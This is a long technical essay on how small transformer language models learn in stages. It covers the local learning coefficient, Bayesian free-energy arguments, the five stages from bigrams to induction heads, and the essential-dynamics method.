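Watanabe proved a more precise version, which adds a term in $\ln\ln n$ and a remainder that stays bounded as $n$ grows. The theorem, as stated in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), requires independent examples, a model that can represent the true distribution exactly, and some technical conditions on the loss. Overlapping stretches of text are not independent, and a small transformer cannot represent the true distribution of text exactly.

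The first term of the formula grows in proportion to $n$, and the second only in proportion to $\ln n$. A simple solution can therefore be more probable than an accurate one when there are few examples, but the accurate one always becomes more probable with enough examples. Suppose that solution *b* has a loss 0.01 lower than solution *a* and an LLC 10 higher. Their free energies are equal when $0.01n=10\ln n$, at about $n=9{,}100$.

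| Examples $n$ | Penalty on *a* for its higher loss, $0.01n$ | Penalty on *b* for its higher LLC, $10\ln n$ | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80.0 | 89.9 | 19,000 to 1 for *a* |
| 9,000 | 90.0 | 91.0 | 2.9 to 1 for *a* |
| 9,500 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 30 to 1 for *b* |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 2,700 to 1 for *b* |

The switch is abrupt because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy. A plot of the more probable solution's LLC against $n$ would be flat up to about 9,100, jump by 10, and then flatten again. A longer series of solutions, each more accurate and more complex than the last, would make the plot a staircase.

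Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the theory to training by reward and give the general condition for a jump. With $\Delta\lambda$ for the gap in LLC and $\Delta\ell$ for the gap in loss (in their case regret, the shortfall in reward), the critical number of examples satisfies

$$\frac{n^*}{\ln n^*}=\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

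They point out that a different prior can delay the jump or remove it. In the example, a prior that gave the region around *b* one-millionth the probability of the region around *a* would add 13.8 to the free energy of *b* and move the jump from about 9,100 to about 10,700 examples.

### From Bayesian inference to gradient training

The free energy formula is a theorem about Bayesian inference and only an analogy for gradient training. A posterior covers all regions at once and can shift probability between distant ones, whereas an optimiser holds a single set of weights and moves it a short way at each step. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) therefore stress that transitions in the posterior and transitions during training need not be related. In their small network, the posterior jumped roughly where the formula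 predicted, but they never observed the same jump in gradient training.

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: when training moves from one solution to another, the posterior also shifts between the same two solutions at some number of examples. They found support for this in most of the transitions they analysed and could not decide the remaining cases. There is no general proof even for deep linear networks, whose training can be solved exactly under suitable assumptions. Levine lists this case as an open problem. He also cites Khan and Rue, who derive stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. Their derivation makes the analogy more plausible, but it doesn't show that training passes through the posterior's jumps in order.

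In the usual picture of learning in stages, the weights pause near critical points of the loss, where the gradient is zero, and move quickly from one to the next. The test loss should then plateau along with the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues saw no clear plateaus in the language model's loss and concluded that this picture probably does not apply. Their working hypothesis is that parts of the model reach critical points for parts of the data. For example, further changes to the weights that store word pairs might barely improve the model's predictions of those pairs, while the total loss continues to fall because the model is learning other patterns.

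The hypothesis would explain why the LLC could level off while the loss does not, but Hoogland and colleagues do not prove it. They justify the method empirically, by checking whether other measurements also change at the stage boundaries.

Hoogland and colleagues use "stage" for the interval between two plateaus, during which the model changes. Elliott and colleagues call that change a "phase transition" and use "phase" for the plateau itself. Hoogland and colleagues took "stage" from developmental biology because "phase transition" suggests something sudden, and one of their stages lasts 33,000 steps.

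### The detection rule

The procedure for finding boundaries has five steps:

1. Estimate the LLC at a series of checkpoints.
2. Fit a smooth curve through the estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that treats the values at nearby times as correlated and so averages out some of the noise.
3. Compute the slope of this curve with respect to $\ln t$, where $t$ is the training step.
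4. Mark a boundary wherever the slope crosses zero, which happens when a rise turns into a fall or a fall into a rise.
5. Between two rises or two falls, mark a boundary where the absolute value of the slope has a local minimum and lies below a chosen tolerance.

The last step requires a local minimum because the slope may stay below the tolerance at many neighbouring checkpoints, which would otherwise all count as boundaries.

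After a researcher chooses the settings, the procedure runs without further judgement. Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether time is on a logarithmic or linear scale. When they relaxed the tolerance for their regression transformer, the procedure returned several more candidate boundaries.

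Checkpoint spacing matters most at the start of training. With one checkpoint every 100 steps, the first 900 steps contain only nine intervals, while the last stage contains 330. Training time doubles between steps 100 and 200 with no estimate in between, so a short plateau there could go unnoticed. Heavier smoothing can also hide detail by merging two nearby bends into one, while lighter smoothing lets noise produce false bends.

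Hoogland and colleagues use logarithmic time because the loss and the LLC change more slowly as training goes on. The slope with respect to $\ln t$ is $t$ times the ordinary slope, so a rise of 10 between steps 10,000 and 20,000 has the same average slope as a rise of 10 between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Using logarithmic time doesn't affect boundaries where the slope is exactly zero, since $t$ times zero is zero, but it can move, add or remove boundaries that depend on the tolerance.

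### The five stages of the two-layer model

The rule places the two-layer language model's stage boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000. The last two columns of the table show each stage's LLC change divided by its length, first in linear time and then in logarithmic time.

| Stage | End step | Change in test loss (nats) | Change in LLC | LLC change per 1,000 steps | LLC change per doubling of training time |
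|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | +29.3 | – |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | +4.0 | +7.9 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | −0.8 | −4.1 |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | +1.0 | +8.6 |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | +0.05 | +1.1 |

Hoogland and colleagues match the first four stages to bigrams, common n-grams, previous-token heads and induction heads. The first two stages, LM1 and LM2, cover 13% of training but account for 79% of the fall in the loss and 85% of the net rise in the LLC.

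How steep the later stages look depends on the time scale. The LLC rises only a quarter as fast per thousand steps in LM4 as in LM2, so all of LM4 could count as flat under a tolerance suited to early training. But the LLC rises slightly faster in LM4 than in LM2 when measured per doubling of training time.

The evidence for the four boundaries also differs. The LLC changes direction at steps 6,500 and 8,500, so identifying those boundaries requires no tolerance. It rises both before and after steps 900 and 17,000, so those boundaries depend on the rise slowing enough to pass the tolerance test. The model's small vocabulary may have sharpened the plateau at step 900.

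In four of the five stages, the loss falls and the LLC rises, as in a typical Bayesian jump, but the timing does not match. Inserting the measured changes into the condition for $n^*$ gives about 42 examples for LM1, 81 for LM2 and 99 for LM4. If an example is one training sequence, all three jumps would occur within the first batch of 100 sequences. The stages actually end after 90,000, 650,000 and 1.7 million sequences. For LM5, the last stage, the condition gives about 14 examples, so it would come before the other three.

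This is not a fair test of the theorem, because the LLC estimates are not reliable as absolute values and the optimiser is not Bayesian. If the true LLC gaps were thousands of times larger, the predicted jumps would come much later. But the calculation means that the formula supports only the direction of the changes in these four stages. It does not explain when the stages occur or why in this order.

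### Other random seeds and the one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as its initial weights. LM1 to LM4 appear in all five runs, but LM5 splits into shorter stages in three of them.

The runs agree on the first four stages, so these stages are unlikely to be accidents of one run. The agreement is weaker evidence that the stages are independent of the method, because all five runs used the same architecture, tokenizer and type of text, and the same general procedure for estimating the LLC. If the estimator has a bias that depends on how far training has progressed, that bias would appear at a similar point in every run.

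LM5 is less well defined. Even in the main run, the procedure could divide it further, but Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training. They also found no significant change in what the model computes during LM5. *Embryology of a Language Model* adopts the five-stage division but describes the main developments of LM5 as undetermined. LM5 is therefore best understood as the rest of training after step 17,000, which contains an unknown number of stages.

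The one-layer model is a more independent check because it is a different network. At step 900, its predictions are closest to the corpus bigram frequencies, the positional embedding begins to improve the loss noticeably, and the scores for common n-grams suddenly start to improve. The same changes happen then in the two-layer model, and the LLC procedure places a boundary at that step in both models.

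In the one-layer model, though, this is the second boundary. The LLC estimate first levels off at about step 400, then falls until step 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate this fall closely. The one-layer model thus has two measured stages in the period the two-layer model spends in LM1, and nobody has identified what separates them.

The one-layer model's estimate may fall between steps 400 and 900 because the model simplifies something, or for a reason unrelated to what it has learned. The estimator settings differed between the two models, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. In both models, a plateau at step 900 coincides with the end of bigram learning, but the number of earlier plateaus differs, so matching stages by their position in the sequence would pair the wrong ones.

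### The small fall in LM3

The LLC falls by only 1.57 during LM3, between 1% and 2% of the estimate, but this fall produces two of the four boundaries. If the LLC had instead risen slightly between steps 6,500 and 8,500, its slope would not have crossed zero at either end. The procedure might have reported one boundary in that interval, or none, depending on the tolerance.

Dividing the fall in the LLC by $n\beta=21.7$ shows that the estimator's random disturbance of the weights raises the loss by 0.07 nats less at the end of LM3 than at the beginning. The loss of the undisturbed model falls by 0.18 nats over the same period. The LLC change is proportional to the difference between this fall and the larger fall in the average loss of the disturbed weights, so a modest error in that average could cancel it.

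Random error is still unlikely to explain the whole effect, because LM3 appears in all five runs. A systematic error is harder to rule out. The estimator is biased downward where the loss has a slope, so a rise of 0.33 in the squared length of the gradient would lower the estimate by 1.57 with no change in degeneracy. Plain SGLD may also exaggerate a real fall, as the tests on deep linear networks suggested. Measuring the gradient at the LM3 checkpoints and repeating the estimates with an adaptive sampler would address both concerns.

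Larger falls occur in other models. In one run of the regression transformer, the LLC estimate fell by 12.3 in one stage and by 44.1 in the next, while the loss hardly changed. Many layer normalisation weights shrank towards zero during these stages, which can make other weights irrelevant and so increase degeneracy. Elliott and colleagues trained a network to find a goal in a grid, and in every run its LLC estimate gradually fell during the final phase even though its behaviour barely changed. A fall in LM3 would therefore not be unusual, but no one has tied a comparable structural change to it. Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that it may involve interactions between attention heads.

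If the fall is real, it is a problem for the Bayesian analogy. LM3 ends with both a lower loss and a lower LLC than it began with, so both terms of the free energy formula are lower for the later solution at every $n$ above 1. The posterior therefore never switches from the earlier solution to the later one as $n$ grows, unless the smaller terms that the formula leaves out reverse the comparison. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that when two solutions have about the same loss, the difference in LLC times $\ln n$ dominates the free-energy gap for large $n$. The posterior then again favours the simpler solution at every large $n$.

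Chen and colleagues had identified this as the main way their hypothesis could fail, because a Bayesian transition to a lower loss should come with a higher LLC. Hoogland and colleagues also say that the theory does not account for stages in which the LLC falls. An optimiser could find the more complex solution first because it is easier to reach from the initial weights, and simplify it later. The formula has terms only for a solution's loss and complexity, not for how hard it is to reach.

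## What the language model learns in each stage

The LLC curve shows where the stages begin and end, but not what the model learns in them, so Hoogland and colleagues computed other measurements at the checkpoints and looked for changes that coincide with the stage boundaries. The bigram, n-gram and ICL scores describe the model's predictions, while the composition, previous-token and prefix-matching scores describe its attention heads.

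### LM1: corpus bigrams

The bigram score measures how closely the model's predictions match the corpus bigram frequencies. With $\tilde q(t'\mid t)$ for the corpus frequency of token $t'$ after token $t$, the score at position $k$ of a text is the cross-entropy

$$B_k=-\sum_{t'}\tilde q(t'\mid t_k)\,\ln p_w(t'\mid t_1,\dots,t_k),$$

averaged over 5,000 texts with one random position in each. The texts and positions stay the same for all checkpoints. A model that reproduced the bigram table exactly would reach the lowest possible value, the entropy of the table itself.

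The score reaches its minimum of 0.3 nats above this limit around step 900, when LM1 ends. At that point, the model gives a typical next token drawn from the table about three quarters of the probability the table gives it, since $e^{-0.3}=0.74$. Afterwards the score rises although the loss keeps falling, because a model that uses earlier tokens has to depart from the table to predict better. The remaining 0.3 nats could come from pairs the model has not yet learned or from context it already uses, and the score can't separate the two.

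Hoogland and colleagues also compared the model's logits on sample texts before and after each stage. In LM1, logits rose for the second halves of split words, such as "te/ll", "des/ire" and "eng/aged", among other tokens. These words are bigrams only because the vocabulary is small, so in the first version of the study, they expected the strength of the bigram stage to depend on the tokenizer's vocabulary size. Repeating the training with the full GPT-2 vocabulary would show whether the plateau at step 900 still appears.

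The regression transformer has no vocabulary, but like the language model, it starts with a prediction that ignores everything before the current token. Its best prediction without any context is zero, and its average squared prediction falls to a minimum of 0.1 shortly after its first stage ends.

### LM2: position and common n-grams

Hoogland and colleagues tested when the model starts to use the positional information that n-grams require by setting the positional embedding to zero at evaluation and measuring the loss at thirteen positions between 1 and 1,000. Removing the embedding made a negligible difference at every position until the end of LM1. After that, the loss was higher without it.

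The embedding, which has one vector per position, also develops a simple shape. At step 6,400, near the end of LM2, a single principal component explains 94.2% of the variation among these vectors, compared with about 61% expected for a random walk. The vectors thus lie close to a line, possibly a curved one, with neighbouring positions near each other. This would make it easier for one head to attend to several recent tokens, which it must do to learn n-grams by itself.

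The n-gram score measures how well the model completes common sequences:

1. Split each of the 50,257 entries in the full GPT-2 vocabulary with the smaller tokenizer. An entry that splits into $n$ tokens is an n-gram.
2. For each $n$, keep the first 1,000. GPT-2's vocabulary comes from repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs, so early entries tend to be common.
3. Give the model each n-gram after a beginning-of-text marker, and average the loss on the last token. Call this $\ell^{\,n}_{\text{gram}}$.
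4. Average the loss at position $n$ in ordinary validation texts. Call this $\ell^{\,n}_{\text{test}}$.
5. Divide the second average by the first: $\ell^{\,n}_{\text{test}}/\ell^{\,n}_{\text{gram}}$.

A score of 1 means the model predicts the end of a common n-gram no better than it predicts the token at the same position in ordinary text. During LM2, the scores for 3-grams and 4-grams rise to several times this baseline. The sample texts include such n-grams as "S/up/reme", "dat/ab/ase" and "f/ram/ew/ork".

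Because the score is one loss divided by another, a general improvement in using context would not by itself raise it. If both losses halved, the score would stay the same. Distant context cannot raise it either, because the model is given only a few tokens in both cases.

The score has other limits. Because it is a ratio, it exaggerates small gains when the n-gram loss is already low. With an ordinary loss of 4 nats, a fall in the n-gram loss from 1 to 0.5 doubles the score from 4 to 8. Some of the gain may also come from bigrams, since "ab" alone makes "ase" somewhat more likely. Comparing the model with the corpus bigram table on the same last tokens would remove that part. GPT-2's tokens also do not join separate words, so the score measures how well the model completes words and gives little information about phrases such as "in order to".

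None of the scores measures skip n-grams. Hoogland and colleagues said in the first version that they could not rule out skip-trigrams as another development in LM2, and Wang and colleagues later described LM2 as the stage in which the model learns both n-grams and skip n-grams. The common n-grams that the researchers measured are therefore probably only part of what the model learns in LM2.

### Early signs of the induction circuit

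The heads that will form the induction circuit begin to connect during LM2, long before they behave like induction heads. The K-composition score measures this connection directly from the weights. For a first-layer head $h_1$, the product $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ of its output and value matrices determines what it writes to the residual stream. For a second-layer head $h_2$, the product $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ determines how it matches queries with keys. The score is

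$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is zero if the second head's keys ignore everything the first head writes. Unrelated heads still score above zero. In a residual stream of width 256, matrices with random orientations give about $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06. Elhage and colleagues, who introduced the score, subtracted the value expected for random matrices.

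Near the start of LM2, the two future induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, begin to compose with first-layer heads. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that the model lays the foundations of the induction circuit before any measurable change in its outputs or attention patterns. At first, the two heads also compose with first-layer heads that don't become part of the circuit. Their composition scores with the two future previous-token heads stay elevated through LM3 and LM4, while their scores with other first-layer heads fall in the later stages. One could tell from the scores during LM2 that the layers were starting to interact, but could hardly have predicted which pairs of heads would keep composing.

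### LM3: previous-token heads

An attention head's previous-token score is the share of its attention that goes from the last token of a sequence to the token just before it. Hoogland and colleagues averaged this score over 10,000 sequences of 16 to 64 tokens, each made up of a beginning-of-text marker followed by random tokens. Because the tokens are random, a head that attends to the preceding token only when the two form a familiar pair gets a low score. A head that spread its attention evenly over 40 tokens would score 0.025.

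Heads 0:1 and 0:4, the two first-layer heads that stand out for their composition with the induction heads, begin to specialise in LM3. Their previous-token scores rise during that stage and continue to rise in LM4. Some other first-layer heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token in LM2, when the model was learning n-grams.

This label explains less than the others. The LLC dip defines the stage, and a rising previous-token score does not obviously explain it. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a noticeable bump in the loss follows both this dip and the earlier one in their one-layer model. A one-layer model cannot form an induction circuit, so its dip must have another cause. The dip in LM3 may have the same cause and only coincide with the new heads.

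### LM4: induction heads

The prefix-matching score tests whether a head can find the right place to copy from. Hoogland and colleagues generated 10,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each has a token *A* in the first half, *B* directly after it and *A* again in the second half, with random tokens elsewhere. The score is the attention from the second *A* to *B*. (An appendix to the 2025 version gives the first *A* as the target, apparently by mistake, since a head that attended there would copy the wrong token. The 2024 version has *B*.)

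A common alternative uses a random sequence of $L$ tokens repeated once. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, write it as

$$\frac1L\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L}\alpha(i,\;i-L+1),$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The current token last occurred at position $i-L$, so the formula looks one position further on.

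In LM4, the prefix-matching score rises for heads 1:6 and 1:7. The ICL score, which is the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50, averaged over 100,000 validation texts, drops. In the sample texts, the model now predicts the pieces of "D/urs/ley" better after the name has appeared once.

Better predictions of repeated text could have many causes, but a model that copies should also wrongly predict a repeat when the text changes. Olsson and colleagues found this mistake in a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. The loss on "Potter" goes up while induction heads form, because the model now expects "D", the start of "Dursley", after "Mrs".

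Olsson and colleagues also tested by intervention whether the missing ingredient is information about the previous token. They changed the attention heads so that each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

$$k_j \;\to\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+(1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}.$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This gives each head information about the previous token that a separate previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. These results support the order of LM3 and LM4, in which the previous-token heads form first.

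LM4 contains at least two separate events. Wang and colleagues disabled one induction head at a time, tracked the ICL score, and found that head 1:7 forms several thousand steps before head 1:6.

### When induction heads form in other models

The timing of LM4 is harder to generalise. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on web text with many combinations of batch size $B$, in sequences, and context length $C$, in tokens. They found that the number of training steps before induction heads emerge is roughly

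$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Predicted and observed times, measured in training tokens, correlated at 0.986. The law held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

The formula gives about 1,400 steps for the two-layer model's batches of 100 sequences and contexts of 1,024 tokens. That is early in LM2, whereas LM4 begins at step 8,500. The smallest model used to derive the formula has about fifteen times as many parameters as the two-layer model and ten times the vocabulary, and Aoyama and colleagues warn that vocabulary size probably affects the timing. This gap is a reason not to treat step 8,500, or LM4's place late in a long sequence of stages, as typical of language models.

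Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text, which apparently must contain enough repetition for copying to be useful. Aoyama and colleagues found that no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the training chunks contained a repeated bigram. In runs where the heads formed, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began.

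### LM5: no clear change

None of the scores changes clearly in LM5, although the loss falls almost as much as in LM4. The scores measure only structures already known from earlier work, so they can miss others. Wang and colleagues later found that some first-layer heads lose simple multigrams after LM3 and begin supplying information to second-layer heads, which predict more complex patterns such as nested brackets. This reorganisation continues into LM5.

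### Choosing metrics after the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues first found the stage boundaries and then looked for metrics that change near them. In the 2024 version, they call these metrics post hoc, because choosing them requires knowing that a stage exists and something about its content. With enough metrics, some will change near almost any boundary. Comparing the same curves with randomly placed boundaries would show how much agreement to expect by chance.

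The risk is smaller for some labels than for others. The induction metrics come from earlier research, so Hoogland and colleagues did not design them to fit these boundaries. The bigram score reaches its only minimum at step 900, the end of LM1, and the positional embedding begins to matter at the same step. Either change could have happened at any step, and both also happen at step 900 in the one-layer model. A gradual rise that continues across a stage boundary, like that of the previous-token score, is weaker evidence because it is much easier to match with a stage. The evidence is therefore strongest for the end of LM1 and weakest for LM3.

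### The same order in models of increasing depth

Comparing fully trained models with different numbers of layers gives the same order without using the LLC. The middle column of the table summarises what Elhage and colleagues found in such models.

| Attention layers | Most advanced strategy after training | Similar stage in the two-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Corpus bigrams | LM1 |
| 1 | Skip-trigrams, including crude copying | LM2 |
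| 2 | Induction heads | LM3 and LM4 |

Olsson and colleagues then followed models of different depths through training. The one-layer model never formed induction heads and gained little in-context learning. In deeper models, the difference in loss between early and late tokens grew abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The loss curves of the small models also first separated from the one-layer model's at this point. Wang and colleagues similarly describe the two-layer model as behaving first like a zero-layer model and then like a one-layer model, before diverging from the latter around LM3.

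The architecture may explain this order. As Elhage and colleagues note, a two-layer model whose heads do not compose is equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads. Bigrams need no attention head, skip-trigrams need one, and induction needs two that compose. Strategies that depend on fewer parts can start reducing the loss sooner. This suggests that some strategies are easier to learn than others, but it doesn't imply that training must pause between them.

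### Behavioural phases across architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) provide evidence from a much wider range of models in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They analysed 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. These included existing transformers and 18 models they trained themselves, with six transformers, six Mamba models and six RWKV models. Mamba and RWKV process text recurrently instead of with attention heads. For each random seed, they trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order.

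Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on about 78,000 English words in sentences that none of the models had seen in training. For each word, they compared the model's log-probability with the word's n-gram log-probability in the model's training corpus, for $n$ from 1 to 5. In every model, the correlation peaked first for single-word frequency, then for bigrams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. The two-layer model's bigram score follows the same pattern, worsening after step 900.

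Frequent words also tend to have high 5-gram probabilities, so simple correlations cannot separate the two influences. A second analysis therefore used a linear regression,

$$\ln p_{\text{model}}\approx \beta_1\ln p_{1}+\beta_5\ln p_{5}+\beta_s\,s,$$

where $p_1$ is the word's frequency, $p_5$ its 5-gram probability and $s$ its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. Michaelov and colleagues put all variables on a common scale, so that the coefficients are comparable, and fitted the regression separately at every checkpoint. The coefficients went through three phases:

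| Phase | Word frequency, $\beta_1$ | 5-gram probability, $\beta_5$ | Similarity in meaning, $\beta_s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply to its peak | Slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Often dips briefly early in the phase |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off |

At the peak of the frequency effect, the three predictors explained 86% to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, and they explained at least half at every later checkpoint. The fit fell most for the largest models, which also moved furthest from word frequency towards 5-grams. Larger models reached the phases earlier in one family but later in another.

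These results make the order of LM1 and LM2 more convincing. They also reduce the worry about the small vocabulary, because these models have full-size tokenizers and the n-grams consist of whole words. A 5,000-token vocabulary may sharpen the boundary at step 900, but models learn bigrams before longer n-grams even without one. Mamba and RWKV follow the same order without attention heads. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction itself may be the main cause.

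The comparison also suggests that LM1 could contain an earlier step in which the model learns single-token frequencies. All the larger models match these frequencies before they match bigrams. Hoogland and colleagues did not compute a score for single-token frequencies, but such a score could help test whether this step explains the one-layer model's unexplained early plateau at about step 400.

The study provides no direct evidence about the induction circuit. Its regression includes only statistics of the training corpus and similarity in meaning, so it leaves out which words have followed each other in the current input. Michaelov and colleagues do cite earlier research in which heads that compute in-context n-grams appeared only after the model had learned the n-grams of its training data.

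## Essential dynamics, or stages read from the model's outputs

Essential dynamics is a method for finding stages in the path that the model's outputs follow during training. Like the LLC, it can be used without knowing in advance what the model will learn. It uses no SGLD sampling, so it cannot share the LLC estimator's errors, and agreement between the two methods would be good evidence that a stage boundary is real. Hoogland and colleagues took the name from molecular dynamics, where researchers use the same technique to study how proteins move. Olsson and colleagues had earlier plotted the training of transformers with up to 13 billion parameters in a similar way.

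### From outputs to a curve

The method reduces the whole training run to a curve in three dimensions:

1. Choose 10,000 output tokens at random, each from a different text and position, and keep them fixed.
2. At each checkpoint, record the model's logit for each of these tokens. The checkpoint is now a list of 10,000 numbers, or one point in a 10,000-dimensional space.
3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the points from all checkpoints. The first component is the direction in which the points vary most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Keep the first three.
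4. Smooth each of the three coordinates over time with a Gaussian kernel, which replaces every value with a weighted average of its neighbours.
5. Plot the smoothed path for each pair of components, which gives three flat pictures, and look for cusps and vertices in them.

The smoothing in step 4 is fairly heavy. The kernel's standard deviation grows from 50 at the start of training to 160 at step 30,000, but Hoogland and colleagues do not state the unit. If the unit is a checkpoint, and checkpoints are 10 steps apart, the standard deviation is always at least 500 steps, a quarter of the length of LM3.

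### Cusps, vertices and forms

At a cusp, the path's velocity and acceleration are both zero, so the path can stop and leave in a new direction. In practice, Hoogland and colleagues look for sharp points.

At a vertex, the path behaves for a moment as if it were orbiting a fixed point. The curve $(t,\,1-t^2)$, a parabola with its top at $(0,1)$, has a vertex at $t=0$. Its squared distance from the point $(0,\tfrac12)$ is

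$$t^2+\left(\tfrac12-t^2\right)^2=\tfrac14+t^4.$$

The $t^2$ terms cancel, so the curve stays close to a circle of radius 1/2. Moving from $t=0$ to $t=0.1$ changes the squared distance from the circle's center by 0.0001. The squared distance from the origin is $1-t^2+t^4$, which changes by 0.0099 over the same interval, about a hundred times as much.

Every point on a smooth, bending curve has a best-fitting circle, called the osculating circle. The curve usually has contact of order three with this circle. At a vertex, the contact is of order four, meaning that the first three derivatives of the squared distance from the circle's centre to the curve are zero. This happens where the curvature momentarily stops changing, as it does at the tip of a parabola. To find vertices, Hoogland and colleagues draw the osculating circles along the path. Near a vertex, many of the circles almost coincide,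 and the curve traced by their centres comes to a sharp point.

They look for forms. A form is a single point in the three-dimensional space that appears in every picture at the same training step, either as a cusp or as the centre of the circle at a vertex. They attach no meaning to a cusp or vertex that appears in only one picture. Like a checkpoint, a form corresponds to a list of 10,000 logits, so one can examine what a model with those outputs would predict.

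### A shortcut on some of the inputs

Hoogland and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might circle around outputs that it never reaches. Suppose that on some set of inputs $J$ there is a shortcut $f_\alpha$, a rule that is not optimal but easy to learn. Let $f_w$ be the model's outputs and $f^*$ the correct ones, and let the loss be the squared error. On $J$, the error splits into two parts:

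$$f_w-f^*=(f_w-f_\alpha)+(f_\alpha-f^*).$$

The toy model assumes that small changes to the weights can easily move the outputs towards the shortcut, but hardly at all from the shortcut towards the correct answer. The gradient of the loss is then approximately

$$\nabla\ell\approx\nabla\Big(\lVert f_w-f_\alpha\rVert^2_{J}+\lVert f_w-f^*\rVert^2_{\text{other inputs}}\Big).$$

If the model learns the shortcut quickly and everything else slowly, it soon gets as close to the shortcut as it can. Its distance from the shortcut then stays nearly constant for a while, as it would at a form, even though the total loss keeps falling. This would fit the language model, whose loss has no clear plateaus.

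The account shows that forms could arise this way, but Hoogland and colleagues assume much of the result. They assume that the distance reaches a minimum with three zero derivatives and do not derive this from the training process. In addition, the language model minimises cross-entropy, not squared error.

### The two forms in the language model

The first three components explain 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance in the language model's outputs. Hoogland and colleagues found two forms along the path the outputs follow during training.

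| | New-word form | Induction form |
|---|---|---|
| Training step | 7,000 | 17,700 |
| Nearest stage boundary | End of LM2, step 6,500 | End of LM4, step 17,000 |
| Steps over which the path circles it | 6,500 to 10,000 | 17,500 to 25,000 |
| Coordinates on the three components | 99, −5, 14 | −21, 33, 30 |

No form marks the end of LM1 or LM3, so essential dynamics supports two of the four LLC boundaries. The path circles the new-word form throughout LM3 and into LM4, with no sign of the boundary between them at step 8,500.

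The match in timing could partly be luck. About 11% of training lies within 700 steps of one of the four boundaries, so two forms placed at random would both land that close about 1% of the time. But the outputs change fastest early in training, which makes turns more likely then, and the search left out most of LM5. If we count only the first 17,700 steps, the probability is about 10%. The result also comes from a single training run. In the regression transformer, three of the four forms lie near LLC boundaries, and the fourth falls in the middle of a stage.

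To interpret the new-word form, Hoogland and colleagues looked at its most extreme logits. The high ones mostly occur where the next token begins with a space and so starts a new word, as when "the" follows "of". The low ones mostly occur inside a word, such as "pl/aint/iff" or "port/ra/it". A model that moved towards this form would end words sooner, and they informally describe the form as a heuristic of keeping words short. Other parts of the gradient can still raise the logits of correct continuations within words.

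This is weak evidence about step 7,000 in particular, because the form's coordinates are 99, −5 and 14, so the first component accounts for 98% of its squared length. That component describes variation over all of training, and Hoogland and colleagues find the same division between new words and word endings in it alone.

The induction form is more distinctive. Its extreme logits often occur at induction patterns, where a pair of tokens from earlier in the text recurs. In one example, the text names the moon Europa twice, and the repeated token is 56 positions after its first occurrence. The second component does not show this pattern, so here the form adds information to the components. The pattern also fits the end of LM4, when the induction heads have formed. However, the extreme values at induction patterns have both signs, whereas a simple copying rule should only raise the logits of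 repeated tokens. The first five of the very low values come from repetitions of the symbol that replaces unreadable characters.

### The consistency check

A form has to fit all three pictures at once, which restricts how each component can behave. Let $\gamma_k(t)$ be the path's coordinate on component $k$, and $q_k$ the form's coordinate. Hoogland and colleagues subtract the condition for each pair of components from the condition for all three and get, for every component at the step of the form,

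$$(\gamma_k-q_k)\,\gamma_k'=0.$$

Each coordinate must therefore either equal that of the form or be at a turning point. Three coordinates were not near a turning point, so Hoogland and colleagues compared their values:

| Step | Component | Path | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1 | 109 | 99 |
| 17,700 | 1 | −31 | −21 |
| 17,700 | 2 | 33 | 33 |

The agreement is reasonable. The two forms are 120 apart on the first component, so a discrepancy of 10 is about 8% of that distance.

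The first comparison is a weak test, though. At step 7,000, the second and third components are near turning points, so the path is moving almost entirely along the first component. The line from the path to the centre of its osculating circle is always perpendicular to the direction of motion, so the centre's first coordinate must be close to the path's, whether or not anything important is happening.

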